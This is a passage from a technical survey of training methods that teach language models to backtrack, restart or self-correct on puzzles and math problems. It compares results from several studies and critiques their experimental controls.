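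To solve a new puzzle, a program samples N attempts from the trained model and keeps those without a marker as candidates. It picks about √N of the attempts with a marker, deletes the last step of each, and has the model continue from there. The program can repeat this b times before it returns the candidate to which the model assigns the highest probability.

The table shows the results for Llama3.2-1B, a small model from 2024, on Countdown puzzles with new sets of numbers. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, and beam search keeps several of the most probable continuations at once.

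| Training data and method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Solutions only, greedy decoding | 28.6% |
| Solutions only, beam search | 31.7% |
| With failures, greedy decoding | 28.9% |
| With failures, beam search | 36.1% |
| With failures, 32 attempts, dropping those with a marker | 70.7% |
| The same, but going back one step from some of them | 73.5% |

The full method solved 45 percentage points more puzzles than ordinary training on solutions, but backtracking accounts for only about 3 of those points. Nearly all of the gain comes from sampling many attempts and discarding the ones the model marked as bad. Letting the model backtrack more than once added little because its later attempts were too similar. Nothing in the training data teaches the model to continue differently after it backtracks, which is the fourth skill from the start of this report.

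The marker therefore works mainly as a detector, but it may not be detecting dead ends. Only a fifth of the failures in the training data are wrong turns, and the rest are arithmetic errors and broken rules. Part of the gain may also come from the sampling, because Yang and colleagues did not sample 32 attempts from the model trained only on solutions and choose among them in the same way.

According to Yang and colleagues, their program treats a step as an error if it departs from a known solution, so some of the steps it labels as errors may be valid. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, the known solution might begin with 10 − 4 = 6. A model that begins with 13 − 10 = 3 has departed from that solution but can still reach 24, because 9 − 3 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24. Putting a backtrack marker after 13 − 10 would teach the model to reject a valid step.

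Yang and colleagues added mazes in a revised version of the paper for AAAI 2026, and the pattern there was different. On 30-by-30 grids, the share of mazes for which Llama3.2-1B found a correct path rose from 50.8% to 83.0% with greedy decoding alone. Sampling eight attempts and dropping the marked ones raised it to 91.8%, and going back one step raised it to 91.9%. Training on failures seems to have improved the model's choice of moves, much as it did for Ye and colleagues.

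Yang and colleagues also used the search to collect correct Countdown answers, trained the model on them, and repeated this three times. The model then solved 79.6% of puzzles with greedy decoding and no backtracking, using an average of 34 tokens. They did not try the same procedure starting from the model trained only on solutions, so the backtracking data may not have been essential to this result.

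### Questions about single states

Chen and colleagues trained on real dead-end states. They used the labels from their depth-first search to make training questions from Sudoku, graph colouring and the Game of 24. The questions are the same two types as in their tests: state checking and state transition.

They used GRPO to train two open reasoning models from early 2025 on a mix of 1,000 of these questions and 1,000 ordinary mathematics problems. For comparison, they trained the same models on 2,000 mathematics problems. GSM8K is a test of school word problems, and MATH is a harder test drawn from competitions.

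| Model and test | Before training | Mathematics only | Mathematics and puzzle states |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 79.7% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH | 63.2% | 70.7% | 71.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GSM8K | 65.5% | 73.6% | 76.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH | 45.6% | 51.1% | 53.1% |

Training on the mixed data gave better results in all four comparisons, even though it contained half as much mathematics. This is the most encouraging result so far for the idea that practice with dead ends carries over to other problems, but it has two weaknesses.

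Responses were limited to 1,024 tokens in both training and testing. Reasoning models often write more than that, and an answer that comes after the limit gets no credit. A model can therefore score higher by learning to finish sooner, and questions about single puzzle states may teach it to do so. The largest gain was also on GSM8K, whose problems need hardly any search. On MATH, where backtracking ought to matter more, the 7B model gained only 0.7 points, which could be chance.

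The other weakness is that Chen and colleagues compared training on puzzle states only with training on no puzzles, and never with training on solvable states alone. Solvable states alone might have produced the same gain, in which case the dead ends contributed nothing. This control would have been easy to run, since they had already labelled the states.

### Learning from the model's own failed branches

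In July 2026, Beresnev and colleagues published Pyligent, a working version of the Diligent Learner theory. Pyligent collects failures from the model being trained and teaches the model when to backtrack and where to return.

The model writes one action at a time. It can add a numbered step, give a final answer, or backtrack to an earlier step by its number, with a reason. Training goes through these stages:

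1. The model learns the format from correct solutions.
2. It continues from partial solutions, beginning near the end as the theory prescribes, usually along five parallel branches, while a validator checks every step.
3. A program turns the branches into new examples. Where a branch succeeded, the model learns to continue. Where a branch broke a rule or got stuck, the example contains the entire branch, and the model learns to answer with a return to the step at which it went wrong.
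4. The model trains on these examples, and the process repeats with an earlier starting point.

Pyligent replaces the failed branch with a short record to keep the model from repeating its mistake. The record contains the first step of the branch, the step where it failed and the validator's reason for the failure. A program, not the model, writes every record, but some training examples include one, so the model learns to continue after it.

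The table compares Pyligent with the same models trained only on correct solutions. The hidden-graph results are for Qwen3-0.6B and the others for Qwen3-4B, both from 2025.

| Task | Solutions only | Pyligent |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden graphs | 3.8% | 76.5% |
| 4-by-4 Sudoku, mixed difficulty | 65% | 82% |
| 4-by-4 Sudoku, hardest puzzles | 48% | 66% |
| Blocksworld | 29.4% | 50.4% |

The abstract of the paper gives the gain on Blocksworld as 13 points, but the detailed results show 21.

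The hidden graphs provide the clearest evidence that a model can learn to backtrack from examples. The model has to find its way from a start to a goal but sees only the moves available from its current position, so it has to try one and go back if it fails. After training on 300 graphs, Pyligent's model went back about twice per graph and chose the best return point 47.7% of the time. The model trained on solutions hardly ever went back and wandered for 24 steps on average, although the solutions were only 5 steps long.

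However, this task makes dead ends easy to detect, because a model on a hopeless branch eventually reaches a position labelled FAIL or one with no moves. It learns what to do once the dead end is obvious, much as it would at the leaves of Wei and Kim's graph.

### Where the gains come from

On Sudoku and Blocksworld, Pyligent differs from ordinary training in more than its use of failed branches. It also trains for many more rounds, and its exploration produces new correct branches as well as failed ones. Beresnev and colleagues separated some of these effects by training a fresh copy of the model once on all the data Pyligent had collected. On the mixed Sudoku puzzles, a model trained on solutions solved 65%. The fresh copy solved 69% or 74%, depending on how Pyligent had explored, and the full method solved 82% or 81% respectively. About half of the gain or more therefore came from the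 repeated rounds of training. Beresnev and colleagues did not test a version without the failed branches, which would have shown how much the failures contributed.

Blocksworld shows most clearly that a model can benefit from this training without backtracking. The task is to rearrange stacks of blocks by picking them up and putting them down one at a time. On 25.2% of the test tasks, Pyligent's model succeeded and the other model failed. A little over 11% of those solutions, or about 3% of all the tasks, included any backtracking. In the rest of those solutions, the model just made better moves. It backtracked 4.5 times per task on average, so it probably did most of its backtracking on tasks it never solved.

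Backtracking should matter little in Blocksworld because every move can be reversed. For example, a robot that has picked up a block can put it down again. The goal is therefore reachable from every legal position, and the only dead ends come from the step limit. The failed branches in the training data can only be illegal moves or plans that ran too long. Backtracking seemed to matter more on long tasks. Where the shortest known plan had 28 moves, about half of the successful attempts included backtracking, but there were few successes at that length.

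The other experiments have a similar mismatch between the failures they train on and true dead ends.

| Source | What counts as a failure in training | Who goes back |
|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues | A branch that the search program left | The model, in its text |
| Ye and colleagues | A quantity named too early | The model, in its text |
| Yang and colleagues | Mostly wrong arithmetic and broken rules | A program, one step at a time |
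| Chen and colleagues | A state with no solution beneath it | The model, in a single move |
| Beresnev and colleagues | Illegal steps, and dead ends that the task reveals | A program, to the step the model names |

Only Chen and colleagues used an exhaustive search to find states that break no rule but still cannot lead to a solution. Pyligent's Sudoku validator, for example, accepts an impossible grid as long as no two digits clash. The model therefore learns to backtrack once a clash has appeared, perhaps several steps after the grid became impossible, and gets no direct practice at predicting the clash.

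In the Qwen3-8B traces that Li and colleagues analysed, steps that broke the rules separated wrong answers from correct ones more clearly than any other error. Training on broken rules addresses those errors, which may explain why accuracy rises anyway. The training is useful, but its success is weak evidence that models learn to detect dead ends.

More training on failed branches does not necessarily help. When Beresnev and colleagues trained the Sudoku model on its failed branches three times per round instead of once, it got better at choosing where to backtrack but worse at choosing the next step, and it usually solved fewer puzzles.

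### A negative result from a very small model

A 2025 student project at Stanford University found that training on backtracking data can produce a worse model than training on ordinary written reasoning. The students trained Qwen 2.5 0.5B on Countdown with 1,000 examples in which the model records its state after each operation and uses numbered markers to return to earlier states. After supervised fine-tuning, it solved 20% of puzzles on a single attempt, compared with 34% for the same model trained on ordinary reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the scores rose to 32% and 56%, and the backtracking model ran out of tokens before answering in 54% of attempts, twice as often as the other model.

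Its output followed the format of a search but did not carry one out. In one attempt, the model gave a state the wrong number, then wrote state markers with no values after them, and finally gave an expression equal to 52 when the target was 19. The students concluded that tracking the markers used up capacity that such a small model needed for arithmetic. They also suspected the training data. They had inserted the dead ends at random, so the examples showed a solver turning back for no reason the model could learn.

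Size cannot be the whole explanation. Gandhi and colleagues taught a model half as large to search in the same game, but with 500,000 examples instead of 1,000. Pyligent succeeded with a model of about the same size and only 300 graphs, but that model did no arithmetic, and a program kept track of its position. A small model can apparently learn to backtrack if it has enough examples or if the task requires little else. The test used only 50 puzzles, with 16 attempts at each, but the difference is probably too large to be due to chance.

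### Choosing the training data

To train a model this way, one has to decide where the failures come from, where the model should backtrack to, what to keep of a failed branch, and how much of the data should be failures.

**Source of failures.** A designer can use a program to insert failures, as Yang and colleagues did, or collect the model's own. The model's own failures are more likely to resemble those it will have to recover from, and they are available even where no program can generate realistic mistakes. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects them for logic problems in ordinary language. One language model reasons step by step, another translates each step into formal logic, and a solver checks whether the conclusion follows. If a step fails the check, the reasoning model tries again from the same point. The training set consists of about 6,000 of these records, each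 with a rejected step, a backtrack marker and a corrected continuation. This kind of solver does not check whether a valid step is useful, so a series of valid steps that leads nowhere still passes.

None of these studies compared a model's own failures with artificial ones on the same task. The nearest evidence comes from Ye and colleagues, who tried an easily made substitute for real mistakes. They took a later step from the correct solution, inserted its opening too early, and followed it with [BACK]. Some of these steps were not mistakes, because the model could already have carried them out. The table gives average accuracy over all their tests, on which the model trained without any mistakes scored 91.8%.

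| Chance of a mistake at each step | Real mistakes | Cheap substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9% | 95.5% |
| 20% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 74.6% |

A few wrongly labelled failures did no harm, but a large number did far more damage than leaving failures out. This is a good reason to check every supposed dead end against all possible solutions instead of a single known one, using an exhaustive solver where one exists. Where no solver exists, failures should probably make up a small part of the data.

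If every failed branch in the data ends right after its first wrong step, the correct response is always to go back one step, and the model never has to choose how far to backtrack. The examples from Ye, Yang, Hu and their colleagues all have this form. To teach that choice, some branches have to continue for several steps after the mistake, and the model has to be trained to return to the latest state from which a solver can still reach a solution.

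Even with such examples, choosing a good return point is difficult. When Pyligent's model backtracked on Blocksworld, it chose the best return point 14.4% of the time. On the hidden graphs, after a return that was not clearly useful, it reached the goal only 11% of the time, and always after a better return later in the same attempt.

Keeping the full text of every failed branch gives the model all the information, but the text soon becomes too long. Gandhi and colleagues limited their puzzles to four numbers because a search with five could take 60,000 tokens, and their model could read only 4,096. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) describes the usual remedy of guiding the search with rough estimates, which shortens the records but makes the search succeed somewhat less often. Deleting failed branches saves space, but the model may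 then repeat them. In the Sudoku experiments of Beresnev and colleagues, models trained and run with short records of failed branches solved notably more puzzles than models without them.

The best format depends on how the model will be used. Pyligent needs a program that deletes text and inserts the record of the failure. A model that reasons alone in a chain of thought has no such program, so its training examples should show it writing the record itself, for instance that 13 + 10 fails because 4, 9 and 23 cannot make 24. It also has to learn to continue with the failed branch still in its context.

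The designer must also decide whether the model should imitate the wrong steps. Yang and colleagues excluded them from the loss, while Hu and colleagues did not. Ye and colleagues found that the choice made little difference when training from scratch but mattered in fine-tuning. With the smallest version of LoRA, accuracy on one set of their hardest problems was 63% when the model imitated the mistakes and 74% when it did not, compared with 78% before fine-tuning. Excluding the wrong steps is safer when starting from an existing model. The backtrack marker should stay in the loss, as should the record if the model has to write one.

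**Share of failed examples.** The results give no single best share. Yang and colleagues got their best results with Llama3.2-1B using 0.5 to 1 failures per solution. With two to four failures per solution, accuracy was usually a few points lower. Chen and colleagues got the highest GSM8K accuracy from the 1.5B model with a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% puzzle states, only some of which were dead ends. These shares are not directly comparable, because a failed example can be a single question or a whole branch.

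It is reasonable to start with dead-end examples as about a fifth of the training data and raise that share only while the model solves more problems. Pyligent's extra training on failures showed that better backtracking alone is not enough reason to add more. The data should also include examples of continuing from solvable states that look hopeless, such as 3, 3, 8 and 8 in the Game of 24. Without these, the model could learn to turn back whenever a problem looks difficult.

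## Teaching recovery from mistakes by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model practises on its own mistakes, so nobody has to write examples of recovery. Researchers first trained recovery this way on a simpler task than backtracking. In this task, which they called self-correction, the model reviews a finished answer and fixes it if it is wrong.

### Asking a model to review its answer

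By 2023, several papers had reported that language models could correct their own reasoning when asked to. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) found that many of these gains depended on outside help. In the earlier experiments, a program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the process as soon as they matched, so the model could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one. With this check, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.1% after one review and 74.7% after two, while Llama-2's fell from 62.0% to 36.5% after two reviews.

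Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their reasoning was correct. This matters most for a model that is usually right, because it has more correct answers to spoil. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, expresses this as a formula:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

Here, a is the accuracy before the review, r is the share of wrong answers the review fixes, and h is the share of right answers it spoils. A model that starts at 50% accuracy and fixes 35% of its wrong answers becomes more accurate as long as it spoils less than 35% of its right ones. If it starts at 90% and fixes the same share, it must spoil less than 3.9%.

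A review also uses computation that could go to fresh attempts instead. Huang and colleagues compared a debate among copies of GPT-3.5 with a majority vote over independent answers. With nine responses each, the debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and the vote scored 88.2%.

### Why imitating corrections was not enough

An obvious remedy is to fine-tune the model on examples of successful corrections. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash before developing their own method, SCoRe. The model answers a MATH problem, is told there might be an error, and answers again. The last two columns of the table are shares of all problems.

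| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating its successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right answers followed by right answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Imitating wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
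| The same, plus right answers followed by right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

A model trained only on examples that ended in a successful correction still changed many answers that were already right. When Kumar and colleagues added examples in which both the first and second answers were right, one version of the model stopped changing the outcome at all. They call this "behaviour collapse", in which the model gives the best first answer it can and then repeats it with little change.

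The other cause of failure was distribution shift. The training data corrected the original model's mistakes, but training changed which mistakes the model made. As training continued, the model got better at correcting the original model's answers but worse at correcting its own new ones.

Reinforcement learning removes the distribution shift, because the model always trains on its current mistakes, but it does not prevent the collapse. The second answer gets the same reward whether the model repeats a correct first answer or corrects a wrong one. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to improve only the second answer, both answers got better, but the gap between them did not grow.

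SCoRe deals with this in two stages. In Stage I, only the second answer earns a reward, and a strong penalty keeps the model's first answers close to those of the original model. The model therefore can't raise its reward by improving the first answer and has to learn to improve on it. Stage II rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α × (reward of second answer − reward of first answer)

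If α is 2 and a right answer earns 1, the total reward over both attempts is 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 2 for being right twice, 0 for being wrong twice and −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. On MATH, the accuracy of the model's first answers rose from 52.6% to 60.0%, so it did not start getting them wrong on purpose, even though these totals seem to reward doing so.

Training with SCoRe made the model's second answer 4.4 percentage points more accurate than its first, when it had previously been 11.2 points less accurate. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers, so the model had mostly learned when to leave an answer alone. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro improved more at fixing wrong answers. On the second attempt, it fixed its answer to 15.2%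 of all problems, up from 7.9%, and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 3.0%, down from 4.9%.

Both parts of the design helped. With both, the second answer was 4.4 points better than the first. The gain was 2.2 points without Stage I and 2.6 without the bonus, although on a test of 500 problems each of these drops amounts to only about ten problems. SCoRe also did better than Huang's debates when the number of responses was equal. A majority vote over 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while 16 solutions with one correction each raised it by 10.5.

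SCoRe trains only part of what backtracking requires. The model reconsiders only when instructed to, always after a complete answer, and then writes a whole new solution. It never has to notice a problem partway through a solution or choose which step to return to. Kumar and colleagues also trained only one round of correction.

### Self-correction in 2025 and 2026

Newer models gain more from a simple request to review their work, at least when they can check the answer. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested several recent models on Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. After one review, the accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% and that of Mistral Large from 34.6% to 65.0%. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems.

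The pattern was very different on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, but it answered only 2.5% of the questions correctly both times. It lost most of its original right answers and found others, which looks more like guessing again than correcting mistakes. Even the gains on SAT may come partly from having a second try, since Stav and colleagues did not compare reviews with additional independent attempts.

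Zhang tested 29 open models on reading comprehension, school mathematics and causal reasoning, and found that reviewing answers lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. Llama-3.1-8B gained the most in mathematics, rising from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, although the review made 19.1% of its correct answers wrong. Its starting score is suspiciously low, since Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Re²*, measured 67.2% for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B on the same test. The review may have helped mainly by letting the model reason at greater length.

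Models may miss their own errors partly because they have seen few examples of self-correction. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. Fourteen open models without reasoning training were on average 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error was in their own text. Most examples in five common fine-tuning datasets contained no words such as "wait" or "however", but two datasets written by reasoning models had medians of 30 and 170 such words per example. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of correction reduced the gap by 76.0%, and just adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%.

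However, planted errors can be very easy to see, such as the claim in one of Tsui's examples that 1 + 1 is 3. When he took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them as part of the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A habit of stopping to reconsider is therefore easy to add, but on its own it would uncover only a small share of a model's real mistakes, so reinforcement learning has to make it useful.

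### What reinforcement learning needs to start with

Reinforcement learning can strengthen backtracking only if the model sometimes backtracks in its own attempts. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) showed how much this matters in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They gave two small models from 2024, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same 250 steps of training on Countdown. Both started with low scores. Qwen reached about 60%, but Llama reached only about 30%.

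The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to count four behaviours in the models' text: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before training, and it checked and backtracked more as its accuracy improved. Even the larger Llama-3.1-70B rarely backtracked.

To test whether these behaviours caused the improvement, they fine-tuned Llama on a small number of Countdown solutions before reinforcement learning, a step they call priming. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the solutions to display particular behaviours. After priming with examples that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen. Priming with empty reasoning, or with placeholder text as long as the real examples, left it at 30% to 35%, so length alone did not help.

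Priming worked equally well when every example ended in a wrong answer. A failed search can still contain many useful steps. For example, a solver may correctly calculate that 8 × 35 is 280, see that this is too high and try something else, even if it never finds the solution. Reinforcement learning then rewards the attempts in which the same habits lead to a right answer.

This finding suggests a use for unsolvable puzzles that involves no reward. Every branch fails in a correct search of an unsolvable Countdown puzzle, so such searches could supply priming examples of noticing failure and trying something else. Gandhi and colleagues did not test this. Their experiments also do not fully isolate the effect of backtracking, because every priming set with real reasoning included it. A set with only checking might have worked too.

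They also primed Llama without using Countdown. They selected mathematical web pages that contained the four behaviours, had another model rewrite them as questions with worked reasoning, and trained Llama on the rewritten text. After reinforcement learning, Llama did about as well as Qwen. A control version trained on pages with few of these behaviours improved much less.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, explain why reinforcement learning can turn such rough habits into good ones while imitation copies their faults. For any habit that appears in some attempts at a problem, GRPO pushes its probability up or down according to

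share of successful attempts with the habit − share of failed attempts with it

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and a pointless step appears in 2 of the 4 successes and 9 of the 12 failures. Reinforcement learning discourages the step because it appears in a smaller share of successes (50%) than failures (75%). Fine-tuning on the successes alone would teach the step, because half of them contain it. In experiments with a small model that simplified strings of symbols, imitating successful attempts improved results faster at first, but then the results levelled off and the model kept taking many invalid steps.

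### How much backtracking to show first

*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of backtracks in the priming examples. A depth-first search program wrote Countdown and Sudoku solutions with a chosen number of wrong branches. Each solution returns to the latest valid decision after every wrong branch and follows the correct path after the last one. The researchers fine-tuned three small models from 2024 on these examples, then trained them with reinforcement learning. The table shows the models' final accuracy.

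| Task and model | No backtracks | 1 | 2 (Countdown) or 5 (Sudoku) | 3 (Countdown) or 10 (Sudoku) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B | 38.9% | 69.7% | 60.8% | 32.4% |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 59.4% | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| Countdown, Llama3.2-3B | 37.6% | 63.0% | 48.2% | 44.4% |
| Sudoku, Qwen2.5-3B | 14.4% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 0.0% |
| Sudoku, Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 20.8% | 32.1% | 28.0% |
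| Sudoku, Llama3.2-3B | 9.6% | 23.4% | 25.2% | 26.9% |

On Countdown, examples with one backtrack were best for all three models and for Qwen3.5-2B, a 2026 model. On Sudoku, examples with five or ten were best. On Arc 1D, where the model has to infer a rule that transforms a row of coloured cells, examples without backtracking were best, and all three models scored at least 90%.

Qwen2.5-3B reached 47.9% on Countdown with reinforcement learning alone, compared with 38.9% when it trained on perfect solutions before reinforcement learning. This fits the theorem about SFT and RLVR, in which training on examples without wrong turns leaves a model unprepared for its own wrong turns. The comparison is not exact because the length limits may have differed.

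Cai and colleagues conclude that harder tasks need more backtracking in the examples. The evidence for a general rule is weak because it comes from three tasks that differ in many other ways, including length. A Sudoku in their data has 30 to 60 empty cells, so five backtracks are at most one for every six cells. A Countdown solution has three to five operations, so a single backtrack is more frequent relative to its length. The Sudoku results are also erratic. The smaller Qwen model scored zero with one backtrack and with ten, which suggests that these training runs failed.

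The number of backtracks in the examples does not determine how often the trained model backtracks. On Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B wrote an average of 109 tokens after priming with perfect solutions and 796 after priming with solutions containing one backtrack. A single backtrack would account for far fewer than the 687 extra tokens. It seems that the examples introduced backtracking and reinforcement learning then made it more frequent.

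Cai and colleagues confirmed on several tasks that examples with wrong answers can be useful. However, when they shuffled the examples so that each puzzle came with the reasoning for another, training almost stopped working. The model had learned the mismatched pairings, and reinforcement learning could not undo this. Priming examples therefore do not need to reach the right answer, but their reasoning has to address the puzzle they are paired with.

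They also ran a small test on MATH, where priming with one backtrack raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B to 25.7%, from 20.8% without backtracks. A much stronger model had rewritten the solutions to add the backtrack, while the solutions without one were the originals, so the rewriting itself may account for some of the gain.

### Letting the model start again

A model with the habit of backtracking still has to learn when to backtrack. Wang and colleagues showed that this decision can matter early in an answer. They took wrong answers from two models, cut them off at various points and had the models continue. Given just the first 20% of a wrong answer, the models were usually much less likely to succeed than when they started afresh.

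Their method, Re², gives the model a way out. At any point it can discard its reasoning and solve the problem again from the beginning. During training, it writes eight attempts at each problem, and a program cuts each one at a random point within its first 80%. The model then continues from each of these openings eight times. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0. If the model chooses to start again, it earns an estimate of its chance of succeeding that way:

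restart reward = c × (1 − s^R) ÷ (1 − s)

Here c is the share of continuations from the seven other openings that reach the correct answer, s is the share that restart, and R is the number of rounds allowed, which was five. The formula adds the chances of succeeding in the first round, in the second after one restart, and so on.

Suppose that 30% of the other continuations are correct, 40% are wrong and 30% restart. A restart then receives a reward of about 0.43. Training encourages restarting after a bad opening from which only one in eight continuations reaches the answer, because continuing earns less on average, and discourages it after a good opening from which six in eight do. The model learns to compare its current position with an average one without any labels for bad positions.

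Before training, models restarted in 0.5% of cases. Re² raised this to more than 30% without any priming. In Qwen2.5-14B, restarts increased sharply during the first 20 training steps and then gradually declined. Wrong answers became much rarer, while correct ones increased slowly. The model first learned to restart instead of giving a doubtful answer, and later needed to restart less often.

Across five models, Re² averaged 2.7 to 5.8 points higher accuracy on five tests than DAPO with the same training budget. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems was 21.2% with Re² and 8.6% with DAPO. In these tests, Re² could keep sampling until it gave an answer, which takes more computation on hard problems. When Wang and colleagues counted every restart as a sample and took a majority vote, Re² was clearly better only above 64 samples. With few samples it could be worse, because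 many samples contained no answer.

Re² helped most on problems the model could already sometimes solve. In one group of these problems, accuracy was 51.2% with DAPO and 81.7% with Re². On problems the original model had never solved, neither method produced correct answers. DAPO usually gave a wrong answer, while Re² almost always started again.

Re² could not learn to solve these problems because of how its reward works. If no attempt succeeds, c is zero, so a restart gets zero reward, just like a wrong answer. All rewards are then equal, so every advantage is zero. The tendency to restart on these problems must therefore have carried over from easier ones. Restarting is more honest than giving a wrong answer, but it does not improve the chance of solving a problem that the model cannot solve.

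Reinforcement learning can sometimes teach a model to solve problems it has never solved before, though. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a model that learned to solve problems at two levels of difficulty where it had failed in 1,024 attempts per problem. It practised only on easier levels, where it learned to combine several basic steps into one, and these shortcuts also worked on the harder problems. A model may therefore need easier problems that build the missing skill, rather than more attempts at the hard ones.

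Restarting is also the simplest form of backtracking. The model always returns to the beginning and keeps no record of what failed, so it may discard good steps and then repeat the bad one. Re² trains the model to notice failure, but not to choose where to return or to remember which branch failed.

### Starting from a past mistake

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, also have the model continue from an unpromising opening, but they do so to make use of problems that the model almost always solves. If the model answers a problem correctly 126 times out of 128, about 78% of groups of 16 attempts contain no failure, and those groups give GRPO no training signal.

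Researchers sampled 128 answers to each of 7,500 MATH problems from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model from 2025. On 2,147 problems, between one and seven of the 128 answers were wrong. For each of these problems, the researchers took one wrong answer, cut it off after 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer from each point. Training then started from the point where the model's success rate was closest to 50%.

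The learning signal is strongest on problems the model solves half the time. When the reward is 0 or 1 and the model succeeds with probability p, the reward's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), and the learning signal grows with this standard deviation. The standard deviation is 0.5 at p = 0.5 but only 0.22 at p = 0.95.

Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Ordinary training on the same problems gave 40.7%, and training on an equal number of new problems of medium difficulty gave 44.0%. Cutting each wrong answer in half gave 44.3%, so measuring the success rate at every cut was not essential. When progress stopped, training on new failures from the improved model raised the average to 45.0%.

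The training also made the model better at recovering from mistakes. On 131 problems, Kim and colleagues had each model continue from the first 30% of one of its own wrong answers. Compared with starting from scratch, this lowered the original model's accuracy from 50.3% to 38.3% and the trained model's from 53.4% to 46.9%. The model trained on new medium problems lost 16.9 points, so higher accuracy alone does not explain the better recovery.

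The trained model did worse than the original when the opening came from a correct answer. Its accuracy rose only to 65.5%, while the original model's rose to 70.3%. Every opening in its training data had come from a failure, so it had probably learned to treat openings in general as unreliable. This resembles false rejection, and training on a mixture of good and bad openings might prevent it. Re² already uses such a mixture, because it cuts openings from all of the model's attempts. Kim and colleagues tested only one small model, on mathematics.

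### Why an unsolvable problem gives no signal

Training from a bad opening differs from training on an unsolvable problem because the model can still recover and solve the problem. Suppose it has to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, and has started with 13 + 10 = 23. It can't make 24 from the remaining numbers, but the original four are still in its context. The model can write that this approach fails, return to the original numbers and find the solution. That attempt then gets a reward of 1, and if other attempts continue with 4, 9 and 23 and get 0, GRPO makes going back more likely. This requires no label for the dead end and no separate reward for recognising it.

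If the same model receives 4, 9 and 23 as a complete puzzle, it has no earlier step to return to. A reward for correct answers gives 0 to a careful search, a careless search and a false equation, so the model learns nothing. The same happens when a solvable puzzle is too hard for it.

The model can then learn only from the other parts of the reward. Cai and colleagues gave a reward of 0.1 for the correct format and 0.9 for the correct answer. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on Sudoku without priming, its reward stayed at 0.1 because it learned the format but never solved a puzzle. A length penalty would be worse on an unsolvable problem, since it would favour the shortest wrong answer.

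Unsolvable problems can contribute to RLVR only if training rewards the model for recognizing that they are unsolvable, as in UnsolvableRL. The model then learns to report that no solution exists. Having the model continue from a bad opening to a solvable problem teaches it to leave a failing approach and finish the task, which is much closer to backtracking.

The two kinds of training could share data. Re² cuts attempts off at random, and Kim and colleagues choose their openings by success rate, so neither method distinguishes a dead end from an arithmetic slip. On puzzles, a solver could find states that break no rule but cannot lead to a solution. Training would give the model the original puzzle and the steps that led to such a state, then reward it for the final answer. Some openings would have to lead to states that can still be solved, so that backtracking is not always the right choice.

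## Deciding whether to backtrack, start again or stop

When an attempt is going badly, a model can return to an earlier step, start again or give up. A developer can also run several independent attempts and keep any that succeeds. Computation spent on one of these options is unavailable for the others, so a model that backtracks well may still solve fewer problems than one that never backtracks.

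### Backtracking against repeated attempts

In the comparison by Gandhi and colleagues, the model trained on written searches could try many paths per Countdown puzzle, while the one trained on solutions had only one attempt. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) removed this advantage in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* by giving both kinds of model the same amount of computation.

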